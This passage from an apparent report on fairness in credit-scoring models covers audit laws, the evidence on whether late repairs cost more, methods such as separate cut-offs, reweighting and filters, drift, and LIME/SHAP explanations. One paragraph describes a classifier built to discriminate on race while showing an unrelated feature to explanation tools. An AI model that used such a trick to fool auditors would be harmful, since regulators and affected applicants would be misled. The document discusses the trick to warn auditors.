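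In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a broader law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025, before any of those duties had started, it postponed them. The EU also adopted detailed duties for high-risk AI and then delayed them shortly before the deadline. A team that had waited in both cases would have saved the cost of preparing.

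### New York City's audit law

The best evidence of how companies respond to a specific mandate comes from New York City. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the software. The audit compares groups' selection rates, but the law sets no minimum ratio between them. If the law covered lending, the bank could publish the original model's ratio of 0.63 and keep using the model.

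For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software assists a decision substantially enough to be covered. The 18 audits would represent half of the covered employers if 36 were covered, but only 5% if 360 were. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

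Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. They concluded that the law had not created an effective system of auditing, partly because it left key points unclear, including which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers settled these points themselves, although they had an interest in the answers, and job applicants had no say.

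Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. Candidates rejected by a program seldom know that the program exists, so enforcement based on complaints will miss most violations.

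None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer, and the law may have had effects they could not detect, such as an employer quietly abandoning a tool after a bad audit. The studies do show that a mandate changes little if companies can decide privately that it does not apply to them. The AI Act partly guards against this. A provider can exempt a system on the high-risk list by concluding that it poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment before release and register the system, and authorities can request the document. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted, so a bank could not use the exemption for a model that scores applicants on their personal finances.

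## Whether late fixes really cost more

A bank in the EU could leave its loan model untested for bias until the AI Act's main duties begin in December 2027. The usual argument against waiting comes from ordinary software engineering, where many people believe correcting a mistake in the requirements costs far more after release than at the start. One well-known estimate is 50 to 200 times as much.

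Whether early work saves money depends heavily on this multiple. In the earlier deferral example, the company had a 50% chance of abandoning the project and valued €1 of later spending at €0.80. If a late repair costs *m* times as much as the early work, waiting costs the company more only when the chance of needing a repair exceeds 1 / (0.5 × 0.8 × *m*), or 2.5/*m*.

| Cost of late repair, relative to early work | Early work pays if the chance of needing a repair exceeds |
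|---|---|
| 200 times | 1.25% |
| 50 times | 5% |
| 15 times | 17% |
| 5 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 83% |

A multiple of 200 would justify almost any precaution, while a multiple of 3 would justify very few on the company's own account.

### Where the figure comes from

McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, credits the figure to a 1988 article by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio and calls it the highest ratio he has seen in print. It covers only requirements defects, and compares those fixed once the software was in use with those fixed soon after developers made them. McConnell attributes the difference to the work that depends on a requirement, since changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

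IBM's white paper *The High Cost of Requirement Errors* sets the cost of correcting an error during coding at 1. On that scale, correcting it costs between 0.1 and 0.2 during the requirements stage and 20 during maintenance. The paper's headline ratio of 200 to 1 comes from dividing 20 by 0.1, but dividing by 0.2 would give 100 to 1.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, looked for evidence that late fixes cost more and found nine sources that drew on real projects. Four of them described large systems of the late 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Boehm reported these four in a 1981 book, and nearly every later citation led back to that book or to related works such as the 1988 article. For two of the four, it is unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine earlier "studies" of rising costs,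 but only one used real project data and four were invented examples. When Menzies and colleagues asked professional developers about 11 common beliefs, the developers agreed most strongly that late fixes cost more, although only 16 people rated that belief.

Boehm later qualified the rule. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a repair after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive. They added "often" because the ratio is closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems. Good design can also reduce the ratio in large systems by confining most fixes to small parts of the code.

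Their article also shows why the ratio of late to early repair costs for a single fault cannot settle whether early care saves money. Highly dependable software cost about 50% more to develop than less dependable software but less to maintain, and over a typical lifetime the two cost about the same. Dependable software came out ahead once the cost of faults to the organisation using it was included. For a commercial billing system, Boehm and Basili estimated that low dependability would roughly triple the cost of ownership, through losses such as lost sales and lawsuits. A bank with an unfair loan model would bear much less of the cost of its errors, because most of the harm falls on the applicants.

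### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the belief on 171 software projects that 45 organisations ran between 2006 and 2014. Developers logged their time in minutes and recorded the stage that introduced each defect and the stage that removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. They acknowledge that this can exaggerate the time per defect when tests are slow and find few defects, which would tend to make late fixes look more time-consuming.

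The times for mistakes made in the requirements were as follows:

| Stage that removed the mistake | Median minutes per fix | 90th percentile, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Testing of single units | 10 | 40 |
| Testing of combined units | 33 | 95 |
| Testing of the whole system | 24 | 126 |

The researchers found no difference between any of these stages, using a statistical procedure that required 99% confidence and disregarded small effects. Across mistakes from all stages, they found only one significant increase, for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

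The study found no consistent rise in repair time, but this does not rule out a rise. Requirements mistakes that lasted until developers tested the combined units took two and a half times as long to fix as those caught in the first review. Repair times varied so widely that this increase was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The results are hard to reconcile with a 50-fold increase during development but are compatible with a twofold or threefold one.

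These findings are also difficult to apply to fairness requirements. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers check their work against personal checklists, colleagues inspect it, and a trained coach checks the records. Two of the four researchers worked at the institute that developed the method. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether this discipline, better tools or the small size of the projects kept the effort of late fixes low. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days, so many "late" fixes came only weeks after the mistake.

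The data also stop before delivery, while the ratio of 50 to 200 applies to software in use. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies showed 40-fold to 100-fold increases even before delivery, so the effect should have been visible in their own data. This is a good reason to doubt the old curve, but their study did not measure repairs after release.

Finally, the projects produced conventional software, such as banking systems and design tools. A typical fix took about ten minutes, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. Adding a fairness requirement to a loan model is a different kind of job, because it means choosing a measure, finding data on both groups and possibly retraining the model.

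### Technical, fairness and ethical debt

Software engineers divide technical debt into two parts. The principal is the cost of removing the shortcut, and the interest is the extra cost of working with it until then. Suppose the bank releases its loan model without an event log. Adding the log would cost €10,000, which is the principal. Without the log, each disputed decision costs the bank an extra €500, which is the interest. After 20 disputes, the bank has paid €10,000 in interest and would still have to pay the principal to get a log.

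Fairness debt applies the idea of technical debt to bias that a team has left unaddressed. *Software Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Freire and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 studies, defines it partly as something that can make later changes "costly or unfeasible". Because costly change is part of the definition, calling an unfair model a debt is not evidence that waiting has made it more expensive to repair.

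Ethical debt is a broader term for the future costs of releasing a system without considering the harm it might do, including unfairness and harm to privacy. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a review of 60 studies, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) treat ethical debt as a risk that makes an AI system less trustworthy if nobody manages it.

The comparison with financial debt is imperfect, because a borrower normally repays their own loan, while an unfair model often harms people outside the project. Among 1,000 applicants from group B, the original loan model refuses 90 more people who would have repaid than it would if it refused such people at the same rate as in group A. If 1,000 people from group B apply every month, delaying the fix by a year means 1,080 additional wrongful refusals.

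The size of a fairness debt is unknown, unlike the balance of a loan. For example, a bank cannot count how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. De Souza Santos and colleagues leave measuring fairness debt to future work. Some of the harm also cannot be undone, as when an applicant loses the chance to buy a house and is approved only later.

The metaphor can also hide the difference between the cost of a repair and the harm done before it. If the bank closes the gap by moving its cut-offs, the change may take as much work after a year as after a month, but another 90 people are wrongly refused each month the bank waits. This is a strong reason to act early, but it does not support the claim that late fixes cost more.

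### What could raise the price of delay in machine learning

Some repairs to a learned system probably become more expensive with time. The best-known account is a 2015 essay by Sculley and colleagues at Google, which Tukur and colleagues classify as conceptual. Huang, Nourian and Griest, who work at the credit-scoring company FICO, apply similar ideas to lending in *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2021). They argue from examples, not measured costs. Five mechanisms are relevant to the loan model.

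The team may never have collected the data it needs. If the bank thinks of its random sample of loans only after a complaint, it must then wait a year for outcomes. The sample would cost no more than it would have at the start, but for that year the bank could not confirm that its repair worked. Huang and colleagues consider a larger version of this remedy, lending to more people from the underrepresented group until the data are balanced, and judge it too slow and expensive for a working lender.

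Changing one component can also shift all the others, a problem that Sculley and colleagues call entanglement. If the bank adds rent payments to the model to improve its predictions for group B, training also changes the weight of income and credit history, so everybody's scores change. The bank then has to reset its cut-offs, repeat its fairness tests and recheck the targets in its refusal letters. It would have done this work only once if it had used rent payments from the beginning.

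Adding a new component can create a similar problem. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that components that are each fair can form an unfair system. Suppose the adjusted loan model approves 90% of repayers in each group, and the bank adds a fraud check that also passes 90% of repayers in each group. In group A, the check stops the same 80 repayers the model already refuses, so 720 of 800 still get loans. In group B, it stops 60 repayers the model would have approved, so only 480 of 600 get loans. The system's true positive rates are 90% and 80%, although neither component has a gap on its own. A team that adds a fairness requirement late must therefore test the model together with everything connected to it.

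Other systems may have come to depend on the model's outputs. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers when the model's owners do not know about them. For example, the bank's credit card department might send offers to everyone with a loan score above 700. If the loan team retrains the model and scores rise, the card department will send more offers without having decided to. Moving the loan cut-offs instead would avoid this because the scores would not change. Huang and colleagues similarly consider fairness measures expensive to change in a working system because its parts are interconnected and must remain compatible with older versions.

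A model's decisions also shape the data used to train its successor. Out of every 1,000 applicants from each group, the original loan model approves 820 in group A and 520 in group B, and the bank gets repayment records only for those it approves. After five such rounds, it would have 4,100 records for group A and 2,600 for group B. If the next model is more cautious where it has few examples, it will refuse more people from group B, and the bank will collect even fewer records for that group.

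Lenders sometimes estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a method called reject inference. Huang and colleagues warn that it can magnify past unfairness. If a lender charged its approved Black customers predatory rates, more of them would default, and the lender could then estimate even higher default rates for the Black applicants it refused.

Finally, the team may not have kept its records. Suppose the bank buys a smaller lender and merges the two sets of loan records, but the smaller lender counted a loan as repaid unless a payment was more than 180 days late. If nobody recorded which loans came from which lender, a later team may be unable to apply one definition of repayment to all of them. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping information about the original datasets with the merged one. Adding a column that names the source would take very little time during the merger,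 but the information might be impossible to recover later at any price, so even a multiple of 200 could be too low.

### Unfairness that can be corrected

Some unfairness is easier to correct than a breach of privacy. If the bank wrongly refused an applicant a loan, it could move the cut-off and invite her to apply again, but it could not undo a leak of her income. In the loan example, moving both cut-offs lets the bank approve 60 more applicants in group B who would repay, without retraining the model.

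To make this correction, the bank would have to reassess all 480 people it refused in group B, because it does not know which 120 of them would have repaid. It may not have kept the records it needs to do this. Some of these applicants will have borrowed elsewhere or abandoned their plans. The correction would also help an applicant who needed the money that week much less than one who could wait a month.

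De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026) are less optimistic in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*. They suggest that fairness debt may be harder to address after release because its effects can become embedded in institutions and society, so changing the software may not be enough. For example, other lenders might have started to treat a refusal by the bank as a sign of poor credit. However, the study examined warning signs during development, such as unbalanced data and improvised testing, using evidence from 25 practitioners on four projects at one company. It did not measure the cost of repairs.

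### Which parts of the claim have data behind them

Data support the claim that requirements mistakes in large, conventional systems became much more expensive to correct after delivery, but most of these data are old and researchers can no longer check them. For small systems, Boehm and Basili's fivefold increase is more plausible than a hundredfold one. The best recent data do not support a steep rise during development, at least for small teams with a disciplined process. For fairness, transparency and explainability requirements in machine learning, the claim that repairs become more expensive after release rests on reasoning and examples.

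A bank deciding which tasks to defer should therefore not assume that they will cost 50 or 200 times as much later. It could estimate the later cost of each task separately. Moving a cut-off costs about the same at any time, so delay mainly harms the people the bank refuses in the meantime. Retraining probably costs more once other systems depend on the scores. Records and random samples should come first, because the bank may be unable to recreate them later.

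## Adding the missing qualities to a system in use

Suppose the bank released its original loan model with none of these requirements, and two years later a complaint leads it to test the model and find the 15-point gap in true positive rates. It has at least five ways to repair the model, listed here roughly from cheapest to dearest:

| Repair | What it changes | When the bank must know an applicant's group |
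|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | The score at which each group gets a loan | At every decision |
| Filter on the output | Some of the scores the model has produced | At every decision |
| Reweighted retraining | How much each past record counts in training | During training and testing |
| New data | The people or facts the model learns from | During testing |
| New prediction target | What the model tries to predict | During testing |

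### Separate cut-offs

The bank can set a separate cut-off for each group without changing the model. It needs only the scores, each applicant's group and a sample of applicants with known outcomes. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), if a decision rule must give two groups equal selection rates, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, the best rule is always a separate cut-off for each group.

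Suppose the original model scores applicants from 0 to 1,000 and the bank approves everyone above 700. To equalise the error rates, the bank raises group A's cut-off to 715 and lowers group B's to 680. An applicant who scores 690 now gets a loan only if she belongs to group B, so the program needs her group as an input to make the decision.

A single cut-off is a poor substitute. Lowering everyone's cut-off to 680 would raise group B's true positive rate to 90%, but group A's would be at least 95%, leaving a gap of 5 to 10 points. A much lower cut-off would close the gap only because the bank would lend to nearly everyone. Approving all 2,000 applicants would turn the bank's profit of 840 units into a loss of 1,000.

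The law often forbids the changes that would make a system in use fairer. According to FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), part of a US banking regulator's examination manual, a lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race or sex, or consider them in any aspect of a credit transaction. It may ask for a self-test, but it may use the answers only to measure a gap between groups, not to close it. Age is an exception, and a lender may consider an elderly applicant's age in her favour. Special-purpose credit programmes are another possible route, but a 2026 rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

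European law is also an obstacle to setting different cut-offs for different groups. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that treating someone worse because of a protected attribute is direct discrimination, which a company cannot justify outside narrow exceptions. The AI Act's new permission to process sensitive data covers only processing that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and does not authorise different cut-offs. Legislators restored the "strictly necessary" threshold after the Commission had proposed a looser one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies must also delete the data afterwards, which suits a single round of retraining better than a rule that depends on knowing every new applicant's group.

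Separate cut-offs have a strong record where the law allows them. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared five approaches on the four public programmes in which the three researchers had earlier found little loss of accuracy. Models built only for accuracy had disparities of 30% to 100% in true positive rates. The approaches were removing the protected attribute, resampling the training records in six ways, training with a fairness constraint, choosing the fairest of many models, and setting separate cut-offs. Only those with separate cut-offs consistently removed the disparities, without appreciable loss of accuracy.

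The other methods gave inconsistent results. Removing race made the Kansas model somewhat less fair on average. Choosing a fairer model for the school donation programme could remove the disparity, but doing so cut precision by nearly half. Separate cut-offs also worked on models that another method had failed to repair.

This is good evidence that some late repairs are easy, since a team can move a cut-off without touching the model. But it comes from programmes that offer help to a fixed number of people, and lending may be a harder case. The researchers acknowledge that their fairness constraint assumed an ordinary cut-off and suited programmes with fixed places poorly. A broader comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), also suggests that late repairs can work. It covered 1,000 models trained on US census survey data, some with fairness methods and some without.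 Setting separate cut-offs for each group on the most accurate unconstrained model matched or beat all of them.

Separate cut-offs can still do harm when the original gap is small. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested an open-source tool that sets them. It narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. Most of the failures with large gaps involved groups of fewer than 30 people in the test data. In another case, the tool chose cut-offs using the model's training records, and the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When the tool used records the model had not seen, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. The bank should therefore choose its cut-offs using records that were not used to train the model.

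A model can also have an equal ratio and still predict badly. On data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After the adjustment, the two rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%. Only 20% of borrowers had actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from the tool's use of a different measure of accuracy, and Narla did not separate that effect from the adjustment's.

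Narla also found that identical runs gave different decisions, because the tool sometimes chooses between cut-offs at random. A bank that used the tool without recording the random draws would fail its own requirement that an auditor be able to reproduce 50 past decisions.

### Filters before and after the model

A filter alters individual scores instead of moving the line for a whole group. Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGuard*, describe one that works as follows:

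1. The filter takes an applicant's record and changes only the protected attribute, for example from group B to group A.
2. It runs the model on both versions. If the decision is the same, it leaves the score alone.
3. If the decision differs, it generates a few artificial records that resemble the applicant but belong to the other group.
4. It runs the model on those records and averages their scores.
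5. The final score is halfway between that average and the applicant's original score.

Suppose a bank requires a 50% chance of repayment, and the model gives an applicant from group B 46% but would pass the same record if it were marked "group A". Four similar artificial records from group A score 52%, 60%, 54% and 58%, an average of 56%. Her final score is 51%, midway between 46% and 56%, so the bank approves her.

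Across five datasets, BiasGuard reduced the average gap in error rates by 31% and lowered accuracy by 0.09%. It changed few decisions. In a recruitment dataset, it changed about 50 of 4,000, compared with 263 for separate cut-offs. It took 11 to 31 times as long as the unfiltered model, but only about 100 seconds for a dataset of 32,561 people.

The paper reports that separate cut-offs made fairness worse on average, which seems to contradict Lamba and colleagues, but its individual results fit Narla's pattern better. It measures the gap between groups as the average of their gaps in true and false positive rates. On four datasets the original gap was 8 points or less, and cut-offs narrowed it on two and widened it on two. On the fifth, the COMPAS reoffending data, cut-offs reduced the gap from 13.5 points to 4.4, while BiasGuard reduced it only to about 9. The loan model's gap on the same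 measure is 17.5 points, so cut-offs look like the better choice if the bank may use them.

BiasGuard acts only if changing the protected attribute changes the decision, so it does not correct a loan model that never uses that attribute but discriminates through proxies.

Another kind of filter alters applicants' data before the model scores them. *AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) trains such a filter to balance accurate predictions against equal treatment, and retrains only the filter when conditions change. One version works without the applicant's group at decision time. Training the filter requires knowing how the score responds to small changes in each input, which many vendors do not disclose. The filter would also complicate refusal letters. If it raised an applicant's income from €30,000 to €32,000 before the model scored her, the letter would have to explain a decision based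 on an income she does not have.

Most methods that adjust a model's outputs raise the same legal difficulty as separate cut-offs for each group, because the adjustment depends on a person's group. *FRAPPE* (2023) notes that existing research on these methods dealt only with adjustments of this kind. A lender that cannot use a person's group when it makes a decision therefore usually has to change the model.

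### Retraining, new data and a new target

Retraining uses the group only while the bank builds and tests the model. In reweighting, a technique that Narla credits to Kamiran and Calders (2012), some past records count for more than others. A record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. If the bank had outcomes for all 2,000 applicants, the weights would be:

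| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |
| Group A, defaulted | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Group B, repaid | 600 | 1.167 | 700 |
| Group B, defaulted | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

In the weighted data both groups repay 70% of the time, so the model is less likely to treat membership of group B, or a proxy for it, as a sign of risk. This pushes the model towards equal selection rates. The bank's requirement limits gaps in error rates, so the bank would still have to test whether reweighting reduced those gaps.

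Results from resampling, which repeats or drops records to achieve an effect similar to reweighting, suggest caution. Lamba and colleagues found that many versions improved fairness in two of the four programmes they studied, but none produced a fair model in the other two. One version led the school donation model to select nobody from the protected group. Good test results also may not carry over to live use, as Amsterdam found after reweighting a welfare model.

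If the model was trained on too little data about group B, the bank needs new data. Huang and colleagues at FICO point out that copying existing records balances the numbers without adding variety. If the bank has 4,100 records from group A and 2,600 from group B, repeating 1,500 of group B's records would even the totals but add no new borrowers. Filling gaps with averages can also mislead. If many people in group B have no recorded rent payments and the bank gives them the average for all customers, they will look more like group A than they are.

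Adding new data can help more. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) describes research in which adding facts about each person improved fairness by up to 38%. Property tax assessment in Cook County, Illinois, provides evidence from a system in use. The county had long valued cheaper homes too highly relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid too much tax. It introduced a more flexible model with more precise location data, starting in Chicago in 2021. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) reports that the average error in Chicago fell from 40% to 28% and that the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes fell by half. In Liu's example, the owner of a $200,000 home would save about $660 a year.

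None of these repairs works if the model predicts the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that an algorithm used in American health care favoured white patients because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as needing less help. Adding direct measures of health to the target greatly reduced the bias.

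The bank's definition of repayment could have a similar fault. Suppose many seasonal workers in group B fall 100 days behind each winter but eventually repay in full. The bank's records list them as defaulters because its limit is 90 days. Cut-offs and weights would not help them, because both rely on those records, and the fairness test would not detect the problem. Changing the target to full repayment would help, but if the loans run for five years, the bank would need to wait for outcomes or already have complete payment histories. It would then have to retrain the model, reset the cut-offs and repeat every test.

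### Repairs that do not last

A successful repair may stop working when conditions change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines cases where the share of people with a given outcome changes but the model's input data for people with each outcome keep the same distribution. Error rates that were equal across groups stay equal after such a change, but equal selection rates may become unequal.

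Suppose the bank has equalised the error rates, so that in both groups the model approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Then a factory closes, and the share of group B who would repay falls from 60% to 50%. Group B's selection rate falls from 62% to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%, and the gap with group A widens from 14 to 21 points. The error rates are still equal, so the model still meets the bank's requirement, but a bank that had promised a selection gap of no more than 15 points would now be in breach. If the closure also left good borrowers with unusual employment gaps, the model might misclassify them as bad ones, and the error rates would diverge too.

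Routine updates do not reliably correct unfairness. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using data on 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They trained the models on data from 2013, then compared unchanged versions with versions they updated whenever predictions for the whole population became unreliable. Fairness gaps between Black and white patients, and between women and men, shifted over the years in both versions. When fairness drifted, updates restored it in some cases and made it worse in others. A bank that updates its model to improve overall accuracy therefore has to repeat the fairness test each time.

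Updating a model separately for each group may work better. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gap in selection rates between racial groups ranged from about 1 to 3 points over several test years, and widened most in a simulated recession. Recalibrating the model by group reduced the gap by 2.6 points on average without making the model worse at ranking borrowers by risk.

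Drift can also make a repair look better or worse than it is. In the southern suburbs of Cook County, Liu found that prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Assessed values did not change between reassessments, so the price rises alone removed part of the over-assessment of cheap homes. The new algorithm, introduced in 2023, had no detectable effect on the remaining over-assessment. Price growth had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest, and the new values there were too high. The algorithm would have looked successful to an auditor who studied only Chicago and useless to one who studied only the southern suburbs. The bank can avoid this mistake by continuing to score new applicants with the old model in the background and comparing both models under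 the same conditions.

Monitoring between full tests helps catch drift early. Narla recommends a method that adds up small excesses over time. The bank could expect a gap of 14 points in selection rates, allow 2 more for normal variation, and raise an alarm when the monthly excesses above 16 total more than 10 points. The 21-point gap after the factory closed would add 5 points a month and trigger the alarm in the third month. Staff would then find that the error rates were still equal, so an alarm should lead to a test, not an automatic correction. Narla tried the method only on simulated drift.

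Huang and colleagues warn that manually chosen cut-offs may stop meeting a fairness limit when the data change, and suggest letting software adjust the cut-offs. This would save work, but identical applicants could get different answers a week apart, and the bank would have to log every change. The software also needs upkeep, and Mim found that only 20 of 62 open-source fairness projects were actively maintained.

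### Side effects on connected systems

A repair can also fail because of a step that comes after the decision. Suppose the bank's pricing program sets interest rates from a table that starts at a score of 700, and charges anyone below that the highest rate. When the bank lowers group B's cut-off to 680, it approves 100 more people, all at the highest rate. Of those 100, 60 would have repaid at a normal rate, but some of them may now default, which makes the model look less accurate and the repair look like a mistake.

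People can also undo a repair. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a case from ride-sharing. Earlier studies had found that drivers discriminated when accepting rides. After platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, researchers found discrimination in cancellations instead. Loan officers who distrust the new approvals in group B could similarly undo the repair by overruling them, so the bank should measure the gap both before and after their decisions.

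### Adding explanations afterwards

A bank can add explanations without changing the model. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods, both work by running the model on altered versions of one applicant's record. LIME produces an explanation in five steps:

1. It makes perhaps a thousand copies of the record and randomly changes some of the facts in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
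3. It gives more weight to copies that are more like the original.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, that reproduces the scores as closely as possible.
5. It reports the weights in the formula as the explanation.

SHAP splits a score among the facts behind it, using a rule Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among cooperating players. For example, the refused applicant described earlier had high debts, a short credit history and a recent change of job, and her refusal score was 0.90. Suppose a typical approved customer scores 0.20, a job change alone gives 0.30, and debts and credit history together give 0.80. The earlier scores for the other combinations still apply.

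SHAP starts with the typical customer and adds the applicant's three facts one at a time, noting how much each raises the score. The amounts depend on the order, so it averages them over all six possible orders:

| Order in which the facts are added | Debts | Credit history | Job change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, history, job | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Debts, job, history | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| History, debts, job | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
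| History, job, debts | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Job, debts, history | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Job, history, debts | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.26** | **0.31** | **0.13** |

The averages add up to 0.70, the difference between her score and the typical customer's. Thirty facts would produce more than a billion combinations to score, so the software usually works from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model.

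These numbers are correct by SHAP's rule, but they would be a poor basis for a refusal letter. Paying off her debts would lower the applicant's refusal score only to 0.85, because her short credit history and job change are enough to keep it high, but she might conclude from the numbers that it would fall by 0.26, to 0.64. The bank would find this problem when it tests its refusal letters by rerunning the model with the suggested changes.

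The result also depends on the comparison. If the bank compared her with a typical customer whose credit history was just as short, SHAP would give credit history a value of zero. LIME has a similar weakness, because its result depends on how quickly a copy's weight falls as the copy becomes less like the original. LIME also generates its copies at random, so two runs can list the same applicant's facts in a different order. Before the bank uses either method, it should fix these choices and check that repeated runs agree.

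LIME and SHAP can miss deliberate discrimination because many of the altered records they use to test a model describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that based its decisions on race for real people but on an unrelated feature for artificial records, and the explanations tended to name the unrelated feature. A bank is unlikely to do this by accident, but a regulator should not accept post-hoc explanations as proof that a model ignores race.

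Replacing the model with an interpretable one avoids the problem. CNAF did something like this at the start of 2026, when it introduced a simpler welfare score. The bank would need to train the new model, test it and reset everything that depends on its scores, which would cost far more than adding SHAP. Training a simple model to imitate the old one's decisions would be quicker, but a good imitation would also refuse 120 people in group B who would have repaid. The bank should train the new model on actual repayments instead, then run it alongside the old one for a few months. If the two disagreed about 200 of 2,000 applicants, loan officers could review those cases before the bank switched.

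A fairness repair may also change what an honest explanation has to include. If the cut-offs are 715 for group A and 680 for group B, an applicant from group A who scores 705 is refused partly because of her group. An American lender cannot simply tell her that she missed the qualifying score, and giving the fuller reason would reveal a practice that the law forbids.

### Rebuilding the records

A bank that kept its model but few documents can recover some of what is missing:

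| Missing item | What the bank can rebuild | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness tests | New results for the current model | What a test at release would have found, unless it kept data from that time |
| Model card | The model's type, the facts it uses and its present error rates | Why the team chose those facts, and which alternatives it rejected |
| Datasheet | The columns, dates and visible gaps in the data | Unrecorded sources, and records that someone deleted during cleaning |
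| Event log | Complete entries from the day logging starts | The values, cut-offs and model versions behind earlier decisions |
| Notice to applicants | A notice for everyone who applies from now on | The chance for earlier applicants to ask for a person to decide |

A document written afterwards can describe the system accurately and still be poor evidence of what the team knew at the time. If the bank writes a model card two years after release, the card will include the 15-point gap, and a reader might assume that someone knew about the gap from the start. The bank should therefore date each entry and mark it as a measurement, a surviving record or someone's recollection. If the source of an entry is unknown, recording that is more useful than a plausible guess, because a later team might rely on the guess when it merges the data with another dataset.

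Old decisions are the hardest to reconstruct. The bank could check its refusal letters, but American law does not require these to list the exact values the model received. Suppose the bank reruns 100 old refusals with its current customer records, and the model again refuses 88. The other 12 customers may have higher incomes now, the cut-off may have moved, or a loan officer may have overruled an approval. Without a log, the bank cannot tell which explanation is correct. Even the 88 may have been refused for different reasons the first time.

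### Systems built on a vendor's model

The bank's chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose language model, so the bank cannot retrain it, although some vendors let customers fine-tune a copy with extra examples. The bank's cheapest option is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as one telling the chatbot to ignore the customer's sex.

Such fixes can work in simple tests but fail in realistic ones. Earlier studies had suggested that instructions against bias could remove racial and gender differences. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks used language models to screen job candidates. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12% despite the instructions. The models favoured Black and female candidates, so a company that had tested only for the opposite bias might have missed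 the problem. Altering the models' internal representations of race and sex kept the differences below 2.5%, but this requires access that vendors of closed models do not usually give. The bank should test its instruction with the complete prompt, including product descriptions and lending rules, instead of with short sample questions.

Fine-tuning changes the model more deeply, but it can improve one measure without solving the underlying problem. For example, the training in *Would this change your answer?* made models' explanations of themselves more useful to weak predictors but misleading to strong ones. A team that checked only with weak predictors would have thought the repair had worked. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose, such as a friendlier tone, could also change how the chatbot treats different customers, so the bank should repeat its fairness test after any fine-tuning.

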